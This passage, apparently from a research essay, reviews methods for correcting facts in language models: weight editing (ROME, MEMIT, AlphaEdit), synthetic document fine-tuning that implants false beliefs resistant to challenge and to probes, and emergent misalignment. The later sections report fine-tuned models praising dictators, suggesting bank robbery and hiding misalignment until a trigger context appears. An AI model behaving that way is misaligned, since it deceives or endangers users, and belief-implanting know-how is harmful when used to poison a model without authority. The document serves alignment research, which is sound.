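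Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the probabilities capable models state are worth taking seriously. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. But a stated probability can be a good measure of what a model believes without being a good target for training. Training the assistant to say "95%" could change the number it reports without changing how it books appointments.

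### Little practice at revising beliefs

If a model can hold consistent beliefs, some setting of its weights should represent the beliefs it would have after revising them rationally. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect a few steps of gradient descent on one answer to find that setting. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a fixed body of text, and human feedback trains it on a fixed set of judgements. Neither process requires the model to take in a new fact and revise its older beliefs to match. Training it to say "17:00" is more prediction of the same kind, so the model may never use whatever ability it has to revise its beliefs.

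There is some evidence that models learn part of this skill anyway. Hase and colleagues cite work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others in which models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from sources that were more useful for predicting later data. But they also cite evidence that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when judging documents.

Later researchers have tried to teach revision directly. *BASIL* (2025) takes a model's estimates before and after it sees new information and checks how well they fit Bayes' theorem. One of its two training methods fine-tunes the model on 600 of its most consistent updates, and the other trains it to prefer the more consistent of two possible updates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested current models on Bayesian updating from information in a prompt, and concluded that models with suitable tools could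 already make complex belief updates in scientific work. A model that can do this in conversation may still fail after a weight edit, because the edit changes an answer without having the model reason about what follows from the change.

### An artificial world with known answers

Hase and colleagues responded to these problems by building a world small enough that they could calculate the right update. Their 1% result on second facts that should have changed comes from this experiment. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering about 47,000 subjects and ten kinds of fact. They paired the kinds so that one affected the other. For example, place of birth affected citizenship, and education affected occupation.

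They then generated ten short sentences for each fact. At least six gave the main answer, and the rest could give other answers. They also added sentences that called a claim true or false, or combined claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus had 204 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They trained a network with 83 million weights on the corpus about five times over, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

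The ideal reasoner starts with a count of 1 for every possible answer and adds 1 for each sentence that supports it. Suppose there are only three schools, and six sentences say that Ann went to school A, four say B and none says C. C then has 1 of the 13 counts, so its probability is 1/13. An edit to C is treated as a large batch of new sentences saying C, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise its probability to 95%. Reaching 95% in this example takes 227 sentences, since (1 + 227)/(13 + 227) = 0.95.

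To update Ann's occupation, the reasoner averages over the schools she may have attended. If 20% of people from A, 10% from B and 70% from C are architects, the probability that Ann is an architect was

(7 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7) / 13 = 0.20

and after the edit it is

(7 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 + 228 × 0.7) / 240 ≈ 0.67

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases and edited the network with a light form of fine-tuning. The table shows how often its answers matched the ideal reasoner's before and after an edit. The last column covers only edits that should have changed its answer about a second fact on the same subject.

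| Question | All edits | Edits that should change the second fact |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| A second fact about the same subject | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| A different kind of fact about another subject | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.98 → 0.98 |

One edit changed the university of the writer Grace Stone Coates. In this artificial world, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The network also didn't assign a high probability to the sentence stating that the edited claim "is true". Across all edits, the gap between the probability the network assigned to a claim and the probability it assigned to the statement that the claim is true grew from 0.40 to 0.52.

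That mismatch was already large before any editing. The network also handled "not", "and" and "or" badly. It had memorised sentences containing these words without learning what they mean. A network this small lacks basic logical skills that larger models have, so part of the failure may come from the network rather than the edit.

The ideal reasoner is also open to question. It predicts Ann's occupation from her education alone, even if the corpus has repeatedly said that she is a film producer. This is correct in the artificial world, because the occupation sentences are generated from education. But in ordinary life, someone who knew Ann as a producer would not conclude that she was a politician after learning that she went to a different university. The network kept its memorised answer, which the test counts as an error but many people would call sensible.

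Results were much better when edits fixed the network's own mistakes. When an edit supplied a fact the network had failed to learn from the corpus, accuracy on that fact rose from 0 to 1.00, and accuracy on second facts fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. This is probably because the network had memorised the second facts separately and already had them right. The 1% figure therefore measures how poorly edits carry over to other answers that need to change, and many real corrections may not require such changes.

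### Training as a series of revisions

Gradient descent changes a network in many small steps, and some researchers treat each step as a belief revision. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) does this for networks with binary inputs and outputs. Each output corresponds to a logical sentence that is true for exactly the inputs that make the output 1. Training changes which inputs do so, so it produces a series of belief sets like those in AGM.

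Take a tiny network that decides whether the clinic can offer an appointment, given the day and the time. It might go through these stages while a developer trains it on the new closing time:

| Stage | Weekday 16:30 | Weekday 17:30 | Saturday 16:30 | Saturday 17:30 | Equivalent sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Yes | Yes | No | No | "It is a weekday" |
| Partway | Yes | No | Yes | No | "It is 16:30" |
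| After | Yes | No | No | No | "It is a weekday and it is 16:30" |

At the partway stage, the network has learned the correction but also offers Saturday appointments after the clinic has closed. In AGM terms, it has ruled out one possible world and now allows another, a change that requires both a revision and a contraction. Aravanis earlier modelled such steps with the crude method that can forget everything except the correction. The new paper shows that lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction can also model them, and that these obey the Darwiche–Pearl rules for repeated corrections.

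This describes training precisely in logical terms, but it doesn't make training rational. The same operations can describe the partway stage, with its false belief about Saturdays, as well as the final one. If the developer stopped training too early, every step up to that point would still count as an orderly revision.

The approach may be more useful for designing learning systems. Aravanis describes work by Nicolas Schwind and others, who built a learner from "improvement operators", which make a new claim more plausible with each correction instead of accepting it at once. The learner can therefore tolerate some wrong examples, and it performed competitively with standard methods at sorting items into two classes. Extending the logical description to language models would be much harder. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions, and the description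 treats each one as a separate world.

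## Changing one fact in a network's weights

Researchers have two main ways to put a new fact into a network's weights without retraining it from scratch. Locate-and-edit methods calculate a small change to the weights that seem to store the old fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the network on thousands of generated texts written as if the new fact were true. Locate-and-edit methods need much less computation, but they mostly change the network's answer about the fact itself, not its answers about what follows from that fact.

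### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first helps turn the network's current state into a list of numbers called a key. The second, W, turns the key into another list, called a value, which the network adds to its state. Locate-and-edit methods assume that a key can represent a subject such as "the clinic", and that its value carries what the network has memorised about the clinic.

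Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers where this happens. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal states. Then they added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved state each time, to see which states brought the right answer back.

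Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks contributed up to 6.6 points at that position, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name. They conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

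### How ROME writes a new value

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in a single middle layer. For the correction "the clinic closes at 17:00", it would take three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "the clinic" and averages the resulting keys to get k\*.
2. Find the value. ROME searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model continue "The clinic closes at" with "17:00". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The clinic is a", so that it still treats the clinic as a clinic.
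3. Write the fact. ROME changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*.

Many changes to W would complete the third step. ROME picks the one that disturbs the values of the stored keys least, as measured by the sum of the squared changes:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where K contains the stored keys, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the old one, so it is the edit itself. "Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Every key's value therefore moves in the same direction, and keys differ only in how far they move. Any other key, k, receives this share of the edit:

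share = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

### Which other facts move

Suppose each key contains only two numbers and the stored keys are uncorrelated, so C is diagonal. The clinic's key is (1, 0), and the 17:30 appointment's key is (0, 1). The pharmacy next door has the key (0.8, 0.6) because the network represents it much like the clinic. The formula gives the 17:30 appointment a share of 0 and the pharmacy a share of 0.8.

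The pharmacy's value moves by 0.8 of the edit even though its hours don't depend on the clinic's, and the appointment that should disappear doesn't move at all. As with gradient descent, the change spreads to facts that the network represents similarly rather than to facts that follow from the edited one. A shift of 0.8 won't always change the model's answer about the pharmacy, though, since it may have no effect on later layers.

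The clinic's address is at risk for another reason. The network processes text from left to right, so its key at the end of "The clinic" is the same whether the sentence continues "closes at" or "is on", and both sentences retrieve v\*. The address survives only if the search in step 2 happened to preserve it, and that step's penalty covers only "The clinic is a". This may partly explain why MEMIT, a successor to ROME, scored only 0.220 on other facts about the edited subject in the SUIT comparison.

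### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. As Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, present it, MEMIT collects the keys and values of the new facts in K₁ and V₁, and those of the facts it should preserve in K₀ and V₀. It then finds the change, Δ, that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

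The first term measures how far the new facts are from their targets, and the second measures the damage to old facts. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

Nobody can list every fact a network stores, so researchers usually estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. ROME requires the edit to store the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts some error in both new and old facts.

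AlphaEdit tries to avoid that compromise by limiting the directions in which W can change. If ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so every preserved key retrieves exactly its old value, however large Δ is. Fang and colleagues calculate a matrix, P, that projects any change onto the directions the preserved keys don't use. With one penalty on the size of the change and another for disturbing the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ, the change becomes

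RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P doesn't depend on the new facts, so an engineer can calculate it once and reuse it.

The guarantee is weaker in practice. Real keys use almost every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is 0.01 or less. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. In the two-number example, the effect of an edit depends heavily on which keys the method tries to protect:

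| Method | Clinic (1, 0) | Pharmacy (0.8, 0.6) | 17:30 appointment (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, uncorrelated stored keys | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ROME, all three keys stored once each | 1 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting the appointment | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting the pharmacy | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AlphaEdit rows omit the penalty on the size of the change. Including it would shrink every non-zero entry. Fully protecting the pharmacy pushes the value for the appointment far in the opposite direction. That value moves along a direction chosen for the clinic's closing time, so the shift has nothing to do with cancelling the appointment. Protecting both the pharmacy and the appointment leaves no direction for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room, but each preserved fact and each earlier edit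 can use up some of it.

### What the usual scores measure

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for a model to adopt. Editing researchers still use it, along with three scores:

| Score | An edit passes if | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The new answer is likelier than the old one on the edited prompt | Whether the model would actually write the new answer or use it in a task |
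| Paraphrase generalisation | The same is true for reworded prompts | Consequences of the fact and reversed statements of it |
| Locality | The old answer stays likelier for similar subjects it is true of | Other facts about the edited subject and the model's general abilities |

For example, if an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the locality score checks that other Seattle landmarks are still in Seattle. In 2022, these were the results for single edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

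| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method in the comparison to do well on all three scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on one fact also made the model give the new answer for most similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes kept the model from giving the new answer when the prompt was reworded.

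All three scores compare the probabilities of a few short answers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the standard tests leave out negative cases, so an edit that only links a prompt to an output can pass for new knowledge. It suggests, among other remedies, asking the edited model whether the new claim is true or false. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) looks for what it calls surface compliance in AlphaEdit and two other recent methods.

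### Consequences that don't follow

Both the SUIT comparison and the 1% result from Hase and colleagues' artificial world showed that edits failed to propagate. Locate-and-edit methods have a particular reason to fail this way, because a consequence of the edited fact often has a different subject, and so a different key, as with the clinic and its 17:30 appointment.

Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so even a reversed statement needs its own edit.

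When an edit does change what a model says about related facts, the new claims may be invented. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. That is consistent with a career in medicine, but the edit gives no reason to believe it. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence. These unwanted side beliefs may even raise the model's score on a paraphrase test, because they are consistent with the new fact.

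### Damage from many successive edits

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit by making 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B with each. MEMIT scored 66% on efficacy and 52% on locality, while AlphaEdit scored 99% and 68%. The unedited model scored 89% on locality, so AlphaEdit's projection still let some neighbouring facts change.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

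| Model and number of edits | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J, 2,000 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 97.8 | 89.7 | 62.2 |

The efficacy score only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model producing noise would get about 50% on all three measures. That is roughly what happened at 5,000 edits, so an efficacy of 49% doesn't mean that half the edits worked. But GPT-J's recovery after another 5,000 edits is strange, since more edits shouldn't repair a ruined model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so I would put little weight on 5,000 as an exact limit.

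The tests of general ability are easier to interpret. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

AlphaEdit doesn't work on every network either. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block in a way that breaks AlphaEdit's calculation. Edited models also sometimes produced incoherent text even when the three main scores matched the original paper's. Faulty text-generation code explained part of this, but replacing it didn't make the edited models coherent.

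Newer methods reportedly hold up over more edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) adapts AlphaEdit's approach and reports better results than competing methods at 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that most existing methods declined sharply on general language tasks after 5,000 edits, while its own method remained stable through 20,000. These are the developers' own results, and AlphaEdit also looked stable over the range its developers tested.

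### Why small changes add up

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* offers an explanation for the damage. A network's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit that shifts the signal by 0.1 in two directions changes it by 1% where the typical signal is 10, but by 1,000% where it is 0.01. In layer 30 of one Llama model, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the weak directions in that layer had the largest relative changes.

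The paper doesn't assume that the weak directions carry anything important, so its analysis shows where a network is fragile but not which abilities it will lose. In its practical tests, editing weights consistently damaged core abilities. The simple alternative of storing new facts as text and looking them up did better in every condition.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found a kind of damage that ordinary tests don't detect. Using only facts that nobody had edited, he gave models a passage that contradicted an answer they remembered and measured the odds they assigned to the two answers. The spread of these odds shows how much a model distinguishes passages it should accept from those it shouldn't.

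After 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B by a light form of fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread had fallen by 36%. The model also became worse at choosing which questions to answer. A random change of the same size to the weights had almost no such effect. This side effect is serious for a corrigible system because earlier corrections could make it worse at judging later ones that arrive as text.

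Anand also found that three of the five pairings of model and method he tried fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked good. A developer who checked only these usual scores would have missed the damage.

### Training on documents that presuppose a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a way to change a fact without locating where the model stores it. In the procedure that *Believe It or Not* describes, a researcher first writes several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact is true, including background, reasons and likely implications. Another language model then plans and writes varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Finally, the researcher fine-tunes the target model to predict the text of these documents.

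For the clinic, the documents might include a staff rota that ends at 17:00, a notice to patients about the last appointment and an email about locking up. The written description also helps with one problem in specifying a correct edit, because the overseer can use it to decide at least some of the edit's consequences instead of leaving them to the network. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something might keep it the same, and the description can state which.

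In the main experiments, researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. Each training run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with the model they mostly used and $16 with a cheaper one. The new belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### How deeply models hold the new fact

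One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the claim, but a model that believed it should answer differently. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

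In one example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked for a better trading algorithm, the document-trained model based its plan on this theory and cited the fictional scientist behind it. The AlphaEdit model mentioned Fibonacci levels, which real traders use, but did not mention the theory.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which makes single-sentence edits, so the researchers had to break each description into short claims. Adding more versions of each claim didn't reliably help. Varying the text did help when training on documents. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much less well on questions about its implications.

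The beliefs also held up when challenged. When the researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, belief in the implanted facts fell only slightly. Most of the beliefs survived a four-turn debate with another model. Giving a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to think made almost no difference, and models reversed their position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

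Instructions in a prompt could make a model use a fact in related tasks, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents while supplying the relevant fact in its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but didn't resist repeated challenges as well as beliefs from synthetic document fine-tuning alone.

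How deeply a fact was implanted depended strongly on its plausibility. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a network's internal activity. A standard probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to find any remaining difference between implanted facts and real ones, still detected most of the implanted facts and missed only the most plausible. A true correction to a clinic's hours would be highly plausible, so it should be among the easier facts to implant.

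Attributing the documents' claims to real institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference to what the model came to believe. Even documents that labelled their claims as false often changed the model's beliefs. Someone who can choose a model's training documents can therefore change its beliefs whether or not they have the authority to correct it.

### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

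Synthetic document fine-tuning can make a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker reduced such mentions, but not to the original model's level. The usual locality score could miss these mentions, because the model might still answer every question about other drugs correctly.

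A smaller, informal experiment measured related beliefs more directly in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The experimenter used a probe to estimate each model's credence in an implanted claim and in 20 statements that the claim should make more likely. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet should make it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons.

| Implanted claim | Model | Change in credence in the claim | Change for related statements |
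|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of mathematical expressions depend on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Related beliefs moved in the expected direction in all three tests of the smaller model, but in only one test of the larger model. The smaller model's credence in unrelated statements also changed, while the larger model's mostly did not. Two models and 20 statements per group are far too few to establish a general trade-off between changing related beliefs and preserving unrelated ones.

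Training on false facts also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. For the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral or truthful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that the false content caused the drop. But training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject matter might explain much of the effect. The experiment implanted only falsehoods, so it is unclear whether true corrections would have the same effect.

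### Comparing the two routes

| | Locate-and-edit methods | Synthetic document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Good for other wordings, poor for consequences | Often good for consequences, less reliable in the informal test |
| Locality after one edit | Usually good for other subjects, less so for the edited subject | The model may mention the fact in unrelated answers |
| Many successive edits | Often damage general abilities, at a point that varies by method and model | Little direct evidence |
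| What the overseer supplies | A subject, a prompt and a new answer | A detailed description of a world where the fact is true |

Synthetic document fine-tuning propagates a changed fact better, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from the network's own reasoning, because the documents describe many of the consequences and a model may learn some of them directly. Still, the fact about gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars, several steps from the original claim. Models trained only on English documents also expressed the new beliefs in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

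The evidence on locality is harder to compare because researchers tested the methods differently. They tested locate-and-edit methods with thousands of successive edits and checked similar subjects after each series. *Believe It or Not* mostly implanted one fact per model and looked for unwanted mentions of it. In one experiment, it implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in an 8-billion-weight model, but this was to study the probes, not to measure lost abilities.

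AlphaEdit would probably make the assistant give the clinic's new closing time, 17:00, in answer to most wordings of the question, but the assistant might well keep booking patients in for 17:30. Training on synthetic documents would be more likely to stop those bookings, especially if some of the documents mentioned the last appointment. But the assistant might then start mentioning the closing time when patients ask about parking.

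## How fine-tuning on a narrow correction changes other beliefs

Correcting an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples about one subject can also change its behavior on very different subjects. Some language models began to praise dictators after being fine-tuned only on insecure computer code. This happens partly because of how a single training step works, and perhaps partly because of what the examples imply about the kind of speaker who would have written them.

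### What one training step does to other answers

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the earlier rule that a training step changes other answers in proportion to the overlap of their gradients. After a step on question x with right answer y, the log-probabilities of the answers to a different question, x′, change by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

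As before, η is the learning rate. G is the gap between the model's probabilities for x and the right answer, so it is large when the model is badly wrong. K is the gradient overlap between the two questions. A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derived an earlier version by Taylor expansion, ignoring terms that are negligible when the step is small.

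Suppose the clinic's assistant gives "17:00" a probability of 0.10 and "18:00" 0.90, both for the clinic and for the pharmacy next door. Treat K as a single number, and let η × K be 0.5 between the clinic's question and itself, and 0.3 between the clinic's question and the pharmacy's. One step of training on the clinic's new closing time then raises the probability of "17:00" to 0.21 for the clinic and 0.16 for the pharmacy. Once the clinic's answer has reached 0.90, G is a ninth as large, so each step shifts the log-odds of both answers a ninth as much. Training therefore changes other answers most while the model still gets the corrected one wrong.

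*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that this one-step influence is symmetric, so a step on the clinic's question affects the pharmacy's as much as a step on the pharmacy's question affects the clinic's. Logical consequence isn't symmetric, because if the clinic shuts for a month, it has no 17:30 appointments, but it can lose the 17:30 slot without shutting.

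The overlap seems fairly steady in practice, although it can change as the network learns. A large change would make the formula useless beyond the first few steps. The same paper cites a finding by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar stability in a network that reads handwritten digits. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole of fine-tuning as approximately linear. If that is right, a developer could measure the overlaps before training and roughly predict which answers will change, but would still not know why insecure code overlaps with questions about dictators.

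### From many examples to one trait

Suppose each training example pushes the weights partly in a direction that all the examples share and partly in a direction of its own. Over n examples, the shared pushes add up to n times the size of one. If the individual pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of n. After 6,000 examples, the shared part has grown 6,000 times and the rest about 77 times, so even a weak shared push can outweigh the rest.

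Fine-tuning examples may share something narrow, such as being written in Python, or a general trait of the speaker. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and others trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then acted as if it were from the 19th century in general. Old bird names are much more common in old texts, although a model could use them without otherwise acting as if it were from that period.

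A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is continuing a 19th-century text, and each old bird name is four times as likely in such a text as in a modern one. After five names the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1. A narrower hypothesis, that the speaker is modern and uses old names only for birds, predicts the examples just as well. If it began 100 times less likely than the 19th-century text, it stays 100 times less likely however many bird names the model sees, and only examples about something else could change that ratio.

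Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the inference account. On the rival accumulation account, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because a trait that the network uses in many contexts would also make gradients overlap.

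If the inference account is right, a correction is risky when one kind of speaker is much more likely than another to produce its examples. A careful receptionist is about as likely as a careless one to say "We close at 17:00", so that example should teach the assistant little about which to be. Hundreds of examples in which the assistant refuses to answer and tells patients to ring someone else could teach it a good deal about what kind of receptionist to be.

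### Insecure code and the security course

The experiments with bird names, insecure code, sports teams and economics show how the effects of narrow training spread beyond the training topic. They don't correct mistakes, but they are relevant because developers also use fine-tuning to make corrections.

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers would not want, such as deceiving people or recommending crimes. The rate of misaligned answers depended a lot on the questions. Nadaf reports that the researchers trained on 6,000 examples and found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had registered in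 advance.

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when it was presented as material for a security course. If the code alone were responsible, the framing should have made no difference. A helpful assistant would give flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, but not to a customer who didn't ask for it.

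The contrast doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, with 400 free-form answers for each version. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational framing. He did find the expected difference at the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more strongly than the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two had in common, and ordinary friendly chat pushed more strongly than either.

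The effect also occurs with training data other than code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Training on wrong answers in any one of many subjects had a similar effect, while training on correct answers in the same subjects did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also had this effect.

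One result from this work resembles a correction. OpenAI took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, it gave no misaligned answers on the test. This narrow correction had a broad, beneficial effect, but it may not have removed the misalignment entirely. Nadaf cites later work by Jan Dubiński and others in which common remedies left misalignment hidden until a particular context brought it out.

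### Preferences and politics

Terry tested whether teaching a model a harmless preference could change its politics. He fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, each on 98 or 99 examples of the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One version learned to name teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, and asked both for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine preregistered political questions.

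Both fine-tuned models moved far from the original, but in much the same direction. They supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did. The original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while both fine-tuned models often gave 0. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

This is evidence that the models did not work out what a Southerner or a Californian would think. Terry suggests that they may just have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any, or that training may have made them less coherent. Training a third model to name a favourite colour would help show whether the changes have anything to do with sport.

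Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found shifts that were easier to interpret. They wrote 200 economics questions and had them answered from a right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced perspective. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and passed content moderation. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved it to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, and fine-tuning it on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers on everyday topics, including holidays and food, also shifted, but by less. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and its accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point. Forced-choice questions, which need no judge, showed the same pattern.

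The balanced answers were not a fully neutral control, because they also moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues then used two sets of 85 prompts, many of them leading, to test how extreme the models could become. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
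| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False claims about food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

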